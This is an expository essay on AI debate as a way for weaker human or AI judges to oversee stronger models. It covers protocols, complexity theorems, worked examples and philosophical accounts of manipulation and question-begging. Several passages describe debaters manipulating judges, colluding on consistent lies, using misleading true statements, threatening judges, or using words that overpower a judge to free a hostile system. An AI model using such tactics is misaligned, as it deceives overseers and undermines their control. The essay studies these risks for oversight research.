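# Persuasion and manipulation in AI debates before a weaker judge

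## How a debate before a weaker judge works, and why legitimacy is in question

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. The judge is a human or a smaller AI model, and it is weaker than the debaters because it has less information, knowledge, reasoning ability or time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It belongs to the field of scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback in training despite human judges' limited skills and time.

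Because the debaters are more capable than the judge, a debater can win without giving good reasons. It may win by showing the judge why its answer is right, or by finding wording that sways this particular judge, whether the answer is true or false. Anyone who relies on the verdict needs a way to tell legitimate wins from illegitimate ones. The judge's weakness makes legitimacy hard to define, since the judge may not understand an argument that would satisfy an expert and may accept one that leaves out something an expert would ask for.

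### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version with two debaters, Alice and Bob, and a human judge:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

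In this version, the debaters choose their own answers and may even give the same one, so neither has to defend a false answer. Many later experiments assign sides so that the judge always hears a case for the wrong answer.

The proposal's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's certainty does not end the debate, because the judge may have forgotten about the passport and felt certain of Bali after Bob's opening. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii partway through, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and switching concedes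 the point.

In a debate of this kind, the judge sees only one line of argument out of all those that bear on the question. Irving and colleagues argue that this line is still evidence about the whole set, provided that strong opponents chose each step. The proposal depends on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Versions of debate differ in what the judge has to reward, which matters for legitimacy. Irving and colleagues suggest the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing", and add that a judge could punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on research at New York University and Anthropic, set a stricter rule, under which a judge who thinks one debater argued much better should still stay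 at 50–50 unless that debater has given a fully satisfactory reason for its answer. By contrast, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had their judge decide only whether Alice's final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning, so a bad argument for the right answer ought to win.

### Why the judge is weak, and what its verdict is for

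A stronger judge would remove the difficulty, but often none is available. Irving and colleagues order tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot demonstrate a robot's backflip, but they can recognise a good one. Answers are harder still to supervise when their flaws are too subtle for a person to notice, even with an explanation. A second AI system might point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed and need a reply, and this exchange becomes a debate. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, in which a novice cannot say whether a master's move is good but can count the score once two masters have finished the game.

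Cost is another reason to use weak judges. Human time is expensive, so developers can train a model to predict how a human would judge, or use an existing model as the judge. To imitate a future in which each generation of models supervises the training of the next, Kenton and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, to judge a more capable model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. Some studies use both human and AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, put debates about scientific and technological discoveries before human participants and weaker language models.

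The verdict can serve as advice. Someone reads the debate, makes up their mind and acts. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a user in this position, who must decide whether to accept an argument that they could not have produced. The debate succeeds if the reader ends up with the right answer and, perhaps, some grasp of why it is right.

The verdict can also be used as a training signal. The winner receives a reward, and reinforcement learning makes whatever the winner did more likely next time. In the 2026 training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge voted eight times on each debate. A debater who won six votes received a reward of 0.75, and its opponent received 0.25. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) treats assigning rewards as a separate purpose from helping a human. Irving and colleagues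 note that after training the system need only state its answer, so the eventual user may never read an argument.

A poor argument for a true answer may do no immediate harm to a reader seeking advice. In training, however, a verdict for that answer rewards the technique used to argue for it, and a technique that persuades the judge without informing it will work for false answers too. Irving and colleagues admitted that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds much like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance and the debaters could collude on a consistent pair of lies.

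### Four ways of being weaker

In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Geoffrey Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" Debaters could know more than the judge in at least four ways, and a debater has to do something different to close each gap.

A judge may be weaker than the debaters because the judge lacks a document they have read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters could reveal short quotations, limited on average to 1.8% of the story per round. Software certified each quotation as verbatim, so debaters could choose which passages to show but could not forge them. The judge could have answered the questions unaided after reading the story.

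The judge may lack background knowledge, such as how long it takes to get a passport or what colour a chemical compound is. A debater can easily state the missing fact, but the judge may be unable to check it and then has to decide whether to take the debater's word for it.

A judge who lacks a concept or a rule of inference has a deeper problem, because even with all the facts, the judge cannot reach the conclusion. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a long proof in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Sometimes the judge can follow the form of a step without understanding its terms. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that if left adjoints are unique and this functor is a left adjoint, then this functor is unique. In other cases, the form of reasoning itself is unfamiliar. For example, weighing several pieces of evidence together may require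 probabilistic reasoning, and a debater who wants to use it must first convince the judge that the method is sound, which Irving and colleagues concede might be impossible.

Finally, the judge may lack the time and memory to follow the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can keep only three in mind at once, and who can therefore follow each step but not the whole debate. Michael and colleagues imposed a mild form of this limit by deducting points from the judge's score for each extra round.

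A judge's inferential resources are the background knowledge, concepts, rules of inference and working capacity it can use to get from premises to a conclusion. Withholding a document does not change these resources. For this reason, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, regarded the hidden article as an artificial handicap and added mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which judge and debaters see the same material but differ in skill. A gap in inferential resources also affects how a judge can treat what it hears. Elasky and colleagues use a protocol in which one debater, the critic, assesses the other's answer. They distinguish a judge that takes the critic's objection as a claim to verify from one that takes it as testimony to summarise. A weak judge may lack the resources to verify the objection.

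### Consultancy, the comparison without an opponent

Researchers test what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy with a judge who sees two possible answers and questions one consultant. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The consultant may write twice as much per round as a debater, so that the judge reads equal amounts in both protocols. Kenton and colleagues tested an open version in 2024, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

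Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. Consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use. As Zhang and colleagues observe, a user typically reviews one model's answer, with nobody arguing the other side.

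### A positive medical test

Suppose a disease affects 1% of people. A test detects 99% of those who have it and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to be ill?

Alice answers 17% and Bob answers 95%. Alice is right. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and the test finds 99 of them. The other 9,900 are healthy, and the test flags 495 of them by mistake. That makes 594 positive results, of which 99 belong to people who are ill: one in six, or about 17%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

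P(ill | positive) = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0099 / 0.0594 ≈ 0.17

The judge does not know Bayes' rule and finds 95% a natural answer, because the test gives a false alarm to only 5% of healthy people. The mistake is to confuse the share of healthy people who test positive (5%) with the share of positive results that come from healthy people (83%).

Many people would agree with this judge. According to *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication*, many assume that a positive result makes illness highly probable, and medical staff often get the calculation wrong too. The numbers are also plausible. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* discusses a screening test for mild cognitive impairment that detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of unaffected people. In a population where about 1%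 have the condition, only about one positive result in seven is correct.

Alice has at least three ways to win.

Alice can cite the formula, put in the numbers and calculate the result. An expert would accept this immediately. The judge can check the arithmetic but has no independent reason to believe the formula is the right one.

Alice can instead count people, as above. The judge then only has to take percentages of round numbers and see that the question concerns the 594 people who tested positive. Bob can still object, but has to say which count is wrong. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* attributes the advantage of such counts to how they keep the relation of part to whole in view. The advantage has limits. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis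 in which 4% of participants solved such problems when they were stated as probabilities, and 24% when they were stated as counts. But those participants had to find the solution themselves, while this judge only has to follow one.

The remaining way is to intimidate the judge with expertise. Alice might declare that any competent epidemiologist knows how low pre-test probability depresses positive predictive value, and that confusing this with specificity is a basic mistake. All of this is true, but it gives the judge almost nothing to check and works by making disagreement feel ignorant. Bob could give an equally learned-sounding speech in favour of 95%, and this judge could not tell who was right.

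If Alice would win in each of these ways, the verdict is correct every time, and a training process based only on verdicts gives the same reward every time. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes the general point that a correct verdict leaves debaters free to choose which true claims to present, in what order and under what framing. Its formal demonstration covers a narrower case, in which a debater leaks information about a hidden variable while still winning. That case is enough to show that a guarantee about the verdict does not cover all of a debate's effects on its judge.

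### Persuasion, manipulation and begging the question

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or decides by communicating with them. Rational persuasion does this by offering reasons. Manipulation changes a belief or choice in a defective way, such as by exploiting a bias, and philosophers disagree about what makes it defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, and sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, considers manipulation pervasive and still poorly understood.

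A speaker can manipulate someone without saying anything false. The encyclopedia entry discusses whether a surgeon manipulates patients by mentioning a 90% survival rate, but not the 10% fatality rate, so that they will agree to the operation more readily. Its list of manipulative tactics also includes making someone doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on the speaker's advice, which is a fair description of how Alice uses jargon.

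An argument begs the question when it assumes what it ought to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example that capital punishment requires an act of murder, so capital punishment is wrong. Where people disagree about whether the practice counts as murder, the premise assumes the answer. The entry classes the fault as epistemic, not logical, since the conclusion may follow from the premise. Whether an argument begs the question can therefore depend on its audience. It begs the question against a judge when it relies on a premise or step that the judge has no reason to accept without already accepting the conclusion. It is debatable whether this describes citing Bayes' rule to a judge who has never met it, because the rule does not restate "17%", but the judge has only Alice's word that the rule is correct.

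Whether it is legitimate to persuade a judge to change its verdict depends on the standard applied, and there are five competing standards. Under the first, whatever wins a fair debate against a capable opponent is legitimate. Under the second, the argument must not beg the question against the judge. The third requires that the way the judge's mind is changed not be manipulative. The fourth requires that the same judge would agree if it had more information, more time or greater reasoning ability. Under the fifth, the judge may accept what it cannot follow if it has good reason to rely on the speaker.

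## The view that a fair contest makes the winning argument legitimate

Under the first of the five standards, a winning argument is legitimate if the contest was fair. A fair contest needs rules that favour neither side and an opponent, Bob, who is as capable as Alice. Bob can then recognise any trick Alice can devise, and he gains by telling the judge about it. He can supply a fact she leaves out or point out a bias she exploits. An argument that still wins after the best available attack has passed a harder test than the weaker judge could have set.

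On this view, nobody has to define manipulation beforehand, either. In the medical example, Alice might try to win by sounding like an epidemiologist. Bob can answer that she has given the judge nothing to check, and she must then count the patients or risk losing. If Bob is a good enough debater, sounding like an expert gains Alice nothing, so she may as well start with the count.

This view assumes that the debaters are well matched. Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other cannot refute, and they propose letting one model play both sides. Speaking order can also give one side an advantage, so they suggest simultaneous statements or a second debate with the order reversed.

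### The central claim about lying

The proposal depends on the claim that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The difficulty of each debater's task depends on the judge, because a refutation counts only if the judge accepts it. The same lie about chemistry may be easy to refute before a chemist but hard to refute before anyone else. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the claim as an empirical one, to be tested in each setting.

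Bob's refutation may itself be a lie. If so, the claim applies to him too, and exposing his lie should be easier for Alice than telling it was for Bob. The honest debater keeps the advantage at every level, provided the debate is long enough to include the last refutation. But the claim does not address true statements that mislead. To cover those, a defender of the view needs the stronger premise that misleading a judge is harder than showing the judge how it is being misled.

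If the claim is true, Irving and colleagues expect both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy). They also hope that ordinary training can get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting debaters will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

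Their one experiment gives the claim modest support. The judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. Without that commitment it won 74.4%. Both debaters searched for their moves with full access to the judge, so they played close to their best. Even with the commitment, about one lie in nine succeeded, and many of these lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the blank space that would have ruled out an 8.

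### What a weak judge can decide

Irving and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that replaces the human judge with a simple computer program, H. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the questions H can settle depend on the length of the debate.

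| What H hears | When the answer is yes | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question q | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One statement x | Some x makes H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| A statement x and a reply y | Some x makes H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many statements in turn | Alice has a winning move against every reply, to the end | PSPACE |

NP contains the questions whose answers are easy to check given the right evidence, as with a completed sudoku. A judge who listens to one adviser can settle these questions. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took, and computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP. It includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns, where no single piece of evidence would convince a novice that the first move was best. A debate can test that claim because an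 opponent may try any reply.

The theorem shows that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play gives the right answer. A designer who can choose the judge can build one that applies the rules of the game without error. Human judges have their own habits of judgement, and Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy. They infer that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits debate, and they leave open whether humans are above that threshold.

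### A disputed sum

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. The judge has time only to add two numbers and look up one entry in the list. The true total is 50,000, and Alice claims 50,100.

1. Alice must state the sum of each half of the list. She says 24,800 and 25,300, and the judge confirms that these add up to 50,100.
2. At least one of the halves must be wrong, since two correct halves would give the true total. Bob knows that the second half comes to 25,200, and points to it.
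3. Alice splits that half into two groups of 256 and states their sums. The judge adds them, and Bob again points to a false one.
4. The groups shrink from 512 numbers to 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.
5. After ten halvings Alice is committed to a claim about one entry, say that number 700 in the list is 147. The judge looks it up, finds 47 and rules against her.

Alice could spread her error over both halves, but then Bob could challenge either one. If she had told the truth, every sum Bob challenged would have been correct, and the last entry would have matched. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the primes below a large limit, with a judge who tests a single number at the end.

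The judge does ten small additions and one look-up instead of 1,023 additions, and sees only one of the 1,024 entries. When Alice's claim survives, the judge's reason to believe her total is that Bob wanted to win and would have steered the debate towards an error if there had been one. A judge with no confidence in Bob would have learned little more than the value of entry 700.

### Where the right answer comes from

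A sum is correct or incorrect whatever the judge thinks. Most questions people want to use debate for have no such independent check, so the theory needs another definition of the right answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define it as whatever a long computation, M, would produce if it put each of its small questions to a human oracle, H. M is a set of instructions, which may be in ordinary language, and H is a person treated as a function that answers the questions.

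Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. H judges whether a study has a clear flaw. Alice follows the instructions and gives a probability for each such judgement, for example a 3/4 chance that a person would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects to that estimate, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

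In this scheme, the judge's verdicts on small questions set the standard for the right answer to the large question. The contest determines what people would have concluded if they had followed the plan patiently enough, so if people predictably make a mistake about a certain kind of study, that mistake counts as part of the right answer.

Someone also has to supply M. In the medical example, one plan is to count the people who test positive, which gives 17%. Another is to subtract the false-alarm rate from 100%, which gives 95%. A contest over whether Alice followed her plan correctly does not settle which plan to use. In a version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice proposes the plan herself and justifies it step by step. M then consists of checking that each step is clearly correct and carrying out the plan. The choice between 17% and 95% then depends on which justification H would accept,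 and so on what the judge finds clear.

### How much work the honest side and the judge must do

The PSPACE result assumes an honest debater with unlimited computing power, which no debater trained in practice will have. The honest side might need exponentially many steps to win. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 paper, removes this assumption. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater can win with work on the order of T log T, even when its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of questions H must answer stays constant however long the computation is.

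Alice writes out the entire computation, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which each debater questions separate copies of the other, which cannot coordinate their answers.

Real people do not always give the same answer twice, so another theorem treats H as random. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², where K measures how strongly small shifts in people's answers can change the final result. Once K approaches the square root of T, debate no longer reduces the number of judgements needed.

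Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard their definition as a formal version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying. Their central claim is a theorem within the model, given the assumptions that a careful person could have checked the whole written-out argument and that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. The theorem does not cover an H that answers some questions wrongly, a case they leave as an open problem.

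In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, across the question and the transcript, to decide correctly. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. Alice writes down every gate's output, and Bob gives the location of an incorrect one. The judge reads the location, that gate's output and its two inputs. For the disputed sum, Alice would write down all 1,023 partial sums at once, and the judge would check one addition or one entry.

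Their main theorem is that the questions a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE. They estimate that the judge would read around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. The exact number depends on the computation but grows slowly. By their formula, it is about 43 for a circuit of a trillion gates. The theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is not known whether the judge could still read so few bits if that power were limited.

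Neither result would matter much if one adviser were enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why researchers added a second. Classical results show that a single untrusted machine can prove very complex claims to a weak checker, but only given a complete mathematical description of the computation. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, so the classical results fail when the computation consults it. Adding an opponent restores them, but Chen and colleagues object that debate then needs two equally able systems with the right incentives, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They prove that one adviser is enough when the computation is robust, meaning that its result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers changed. The judge can then spot-check a few answers, so an argument on a robust question can earn acceptance without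 defeating an opponent.

### Conditions that favour the truth

In the theorems so far, a debater can make a sweeping claim and defend whichever part the opponent attacks. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a more restricted game. The world is a list of features, and each debater gets N turns, revealing the true value of one feature per turn. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on each revealed value, but doesn't account for the debaters choosing which features to reveal.

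If the answer depends on at most N features, the truth wins because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With one more relevant feature, this is no longer guaranteed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error can then reach 1, and for some questions it averages 1/2.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about whether all 20 doors of a building are locked. Each door is equally likely to be locked or not, and each debater has ten turns. All 20 are in fact locked. Alice shows the judge ten locked doors while Bob talks about the windows. The judge puts the chance that the other ten are all locked at 1 in 1,024, so Bob wins even though Alice is right. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other. They also describe unstable debates, in which the last speaker always wins or the judge stays undecided until the last fact is presented.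 In other debates, a debater stalls by raising plausible problems that take the opponent several turns to explain away.

They find two kinds of question on which debate does better:

- **Independent evidence.** When each fact bears on the answer separately, as with the pros and cons of a car, the judge can add up the weights of the facts. Both debaters present their strongest points, and the order of speaking stops mattering. The remaining error depends on how far the evidence that one side left unsaid outweighs the other's.
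- **Bounded weights.** Suppose each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, and debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time. The error after N rounds is then at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L is the most that the answer could vary and the brackets mean rounding down. After 100 rounds that is L/1,024.

The locked doors would not be a problem under the rules used for the disputed sum. Alice would claim that all 20 are locked, Bob would have to name an open one, and the judge would try the handle. Kovařík and Carey themselves think that high-level claims like Alice's, which an opponent can hold a debater to, are critical to the success of debate. Whether an argument survives therefore depends as much on the rules as on the argument itself.

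### A move that stops the judge from listening

The case for the contest depends on the judge reading Bob's reply and still being able to weigh it. Alice might threaten the judge, or warn that reading Bob's next message is dangerous. A sufficiently capable system might even find words that immediately overpower a person's judgement, much as a malformed message can crash a computer. Bob cannot undo any of this with a better argument. Kovařík and Carey add that bribes and threats can work even if the debater cannot carry them out, as long as the judge believes them.

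Irving and colleagues reply that a single short sentence is unlikely to take over someone's mind. If the rules keep statements short, an attack needs many of them, and the other debater can win by pointing out the attack.

The judge still has to decide how to respond when Bob warns that Alice is dangerous, since a losing debater could give a false warning. Suppose the judge stops reading Alice whenever Bob gives this warning, but gives him only a 25% chance of winning to discourage false ones. Then an Alice who really is attacking the judge wins 75% of the time even when Bob catches her. Raising Bob's chance doesn't solve the problem, because any debater whose chance of winning is otherwise lower will gain by giving a false warning. The judge does better to keep reading and make Bob explain the danger in words that Alice can answer.

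That is a good answer to gradual manipulation, but it fails when it is unsafe for the judge to keep reading. Irving and colleagues note that people might notice early successes at manipulation, for instance if whoever speaks first begins to win every time, but not if the first success is enough to free a hostile system. Anyone who holds this view must therefore rule out some moves before the contest starts, and cannot use the contest to decide which ones.

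### Catching a lie and finding the truth

In the earlier example of the 1,024 numbers, Alice might give the correct total, 50,000, but misstate the sums of both halves by amounts that cancel out. Bob then exposes one of the errors. Alice's total is still right, and if Bob has claimed 51,000, nothing the judge has seen supports his figure.

A judge who votes for whichever total now seems more likely has little reason to favour Bob. Bob therefore gains little by exposing errors, and Alice gains little by offering partial sums for him to attack. A judge could instead rule against the first debater caught in a falsehood. That rewards Bob for finding errors, but Alice can make sure she is never caught by stating her total and refusing to break it down.

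Better rules remove part of the difficulty. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in late 2019, describes a procedure in which each side supports its position with a few claims and objects to the other side's claims. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate. If the debaters concede every objection before the rounds run out, the judge assumes that each objection would probably have held up and that no other claim is open to an obvious objection.

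Under these rules Alice would lose for misstating the halves, even though her total is right. This makes sense as a reward in training, since debaters who misstate things lose until they stop. But the verdict is wrong as advice about this sum. It would be reliable only if the judge could assume skilled play, because a skilled debater with the right total would never misstate a half. Barnes and colleagues told their judges that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and truthful, and the experimenters had arranged for this to be true. A judge outside the laboratory has no such assurance. Bowman's stricter 50–50 rule protects the judge's beliefs better but gives Bob less reason to expose mistakes.

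### Winning in equilibrium and winning in practice

The theorems are about which arguments win in equilibrium, when both sides play as well as they can. The claim that a surviving argument deserves to win is also about equilibrium, but an actual verdict shows only that the argument beat the opponent it happened to face.

The type of equilibrium affects how wide the gap is likely to be. An earlier protocol guaranteed that Bob has a winning response to any dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, but that response may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) make honesty a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. Their guarantee also holds for each question separately, while the earlier one held only on average. They expect training to be more stable as a result.

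In one example, the judge will accept a statistical assumption if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption in fact lacks a majority, she must have misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob then has at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a misdescribed paper by picking one at random from those she cites. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single misdescribed paper could overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets him win by showing that her case is too sensitive to small errors.

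When the disputed paper needs a debate of its own, the chances at each level multiply together. After five levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim in one run is at least 1 in 1,024 (4⁵). The debate would need many repetitions, but a full search at 99 papers per level would cover about 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. They exclude arguments that depend on every detail, including obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can efficiently find the error.

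Training may not reach an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and, because they no longer encounter lies, lose the ability to expose them. One debater then starts lying again and beats an opponent that could once have exposed the lie.

Barnes and colleagues saw something similar with people. In theory, the honest debater can always focus on the flaw in the other side's case. But in their free-form debates about physics puzzles, the dishonest debater often dodged the question, claimed not to understand it or repeated their own most attractive point. When asked what would happen to the water level if a melting block of ice varied in density, one asked what "varying" meant and replied with another question. Intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate still could not reliably find the right answer. The experimenters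 had wanted more than 90% accuracy because they thought honesty should have a clear and systematic advantage. They added structured rounds and cross-examination to try to bring practice closer to the theory.

Two measurements can show that a debate has not settled. Kovařík and Carey recommend reversing the order of speaking, since a large change in the debaters' rewards suggests that the debate is far from tracking the truth. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after successive statements, to see whether new statements are still changing it at the end. Neither test would detect a bias that the debaters cannot talk the judge out of, because the verdict would be steady and the same in either order.

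## The view that an argument must not beg the question against its judge

On a second view of legitimacy, the winning argument must start from premises that this particular judge has reason to accept and proceed by steps that it has reason to take, without assuming the disputed answer. A fair contest is not enough on this view, because a debater can win one with an argument that gives the judge no reason to believe its conclusion. For example, Bob might fail to think of a reply, or the judge might give up trying to follow.

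Philosophers agree that begging the question is a fault, but disagree about what the fault is. Caravello separates formal accounts from epistemic ones, which refer to what people know, believe or presuppose. The choice of account matters for debate because on some accounts the fault is in the argument itself, while on others it is in offering the argument to a particular person.

### Four accounts of the fault

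On the simplest account, an argument begs the question when its premise restates its conclusion. CAUL OER Collective's *Question-Begging Arguments* gives the example of arguing that Joe Biden is the president of the US because Joe Biden is the president of the US. The premise was true when the textbook appeared, and the argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premise is. But the argument is useless, because nobody who doubts the conclusion will grant the premise.

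This account misses circular arguments that take more than one step. Suppose an employer asks whether Reed is honest. Reed refers the employer to Cole, who says Reed is honest. When the employer asks why anyone should trust Cole, Reed vouches for him. Neither premise restates "Reed is honest", but the employer has no reason to believe Cole without already trusting Reed.

John Biro (1977) held that an argument begs the question if nobody could know its premises independently of its conclusion. David Sanford, in *Begging the Question* (1972), related the charge to the beliefs of the person, or the sort of person, whom the argument addresses. On his view, which he developed further in 1981, an argument begs the question for someone who believes a premise only because they already believe the conclusion, or who would believe the premise only if they already believed the conclusion.

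Sanford and Biro disagree about this argument: the keys are in the drawer or in the coat, and they are not in the coat, so they are in the drawer. One person has heard from a cleaner that the keys are in one of the two places, and learns something by checking the coat. Another person saw the keys in the drawer and believes the "or" statement only for that reason, so the argument leads back to what that person already believed. Sanford's account implies that the argument begs the question for the second person only. Biro's implies that it does not beg the question at all, since someone can know the first premise without knowing where the keys are. McKeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, gives a test for individual reasoners, which is to list every premise, direct or indirect, that the reasoner would have to accept in order to accept the conclusion, and check whether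 the conclusion is on the list.

Richard Robinson (1971) traced the charge of begging the question to an old debating game in which one player had to build a case from statements the other granted. Asking the opponent to grant the very point in dispute broke the rules, but Robinson thought that outside the game this was no defect in an argument. The game's rule is a poor general standard because it lets an opponent defeat an argument just by refusing to grant a premise. Someone who argues from photographs taken in orbit that the Earth is round would beg the question against anyone who insists that all such photographs are forgeries. Douglas Walton (1994) offered a more demanding version based on the burden of proof. If the opponent challenges the photographs, the speaker must give some support for them, and begs the question by evading that obligation.

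Classical disputants tried to convince each other, but in AI debate Alice has to convince the judge, and Bob gains by refusing to grant any premise that helps her. Bob's refusal therefore matters only if it leaves the judge without a reason to accept the premise.

Frank Jackson (1984) explains begging the question in terms of what arguing is for. A speaker who states a premise invites the hearer to borrow the speaker's evidence for it. The argument begs the question if anyone who doubted the conclusion would have background beliefs that make this evidence worthless. Suppose a gallery guide argues that a wall looks red, so it is red, and so it is not a white wall under red light. This gives a visitor who suspects the lighting no reason to accept the conclusion, because a white wall under red light would also look red. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (1999) also ties the fault to the use that someone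 makes of an argument, so the same words can succeed at one purpose and fail at another. This fits debate well, since a debater's purpose is to give an undecided judge a reason to decide one way.

### Whether every valid argument begs the question

If the premises of a valid argument are true, its conclusion must be true. It can therefore seem that anyone who accepts the premises has already accepted the conclusion, and that every valid argument begs the question. Michael Dummett calls this Mill's dilemma, after John Stuart Mill. A standard that ruled out all valid arguments would be useless to a judge.

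Dummett, in *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, points out that one person can learn two premises from different informants and be the first to put them together. That explains how deduction helps an individual, but not how it could add to collective knowledge. Deduction clearly does add to collective knowledge, because otherwise anyone who accepted the axioms of a mathematical theory would already have recognised all its theorems.

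Dummett's example is Leonhard Euler's proof that anyone who crossed every bridge in Königsberg on a single journey crossed at least one of them twice. An observer could watch someone cross all the bridges without noticing the repetition. The proof shows how to rearrange what the observer saw so that the repetition becomes visible. Dummett compares deduction to a child's growth, which is imperceptible over a day but considerable over a year. Each step in a proof must likewise make some progress, however small, or the whole proof would make none.

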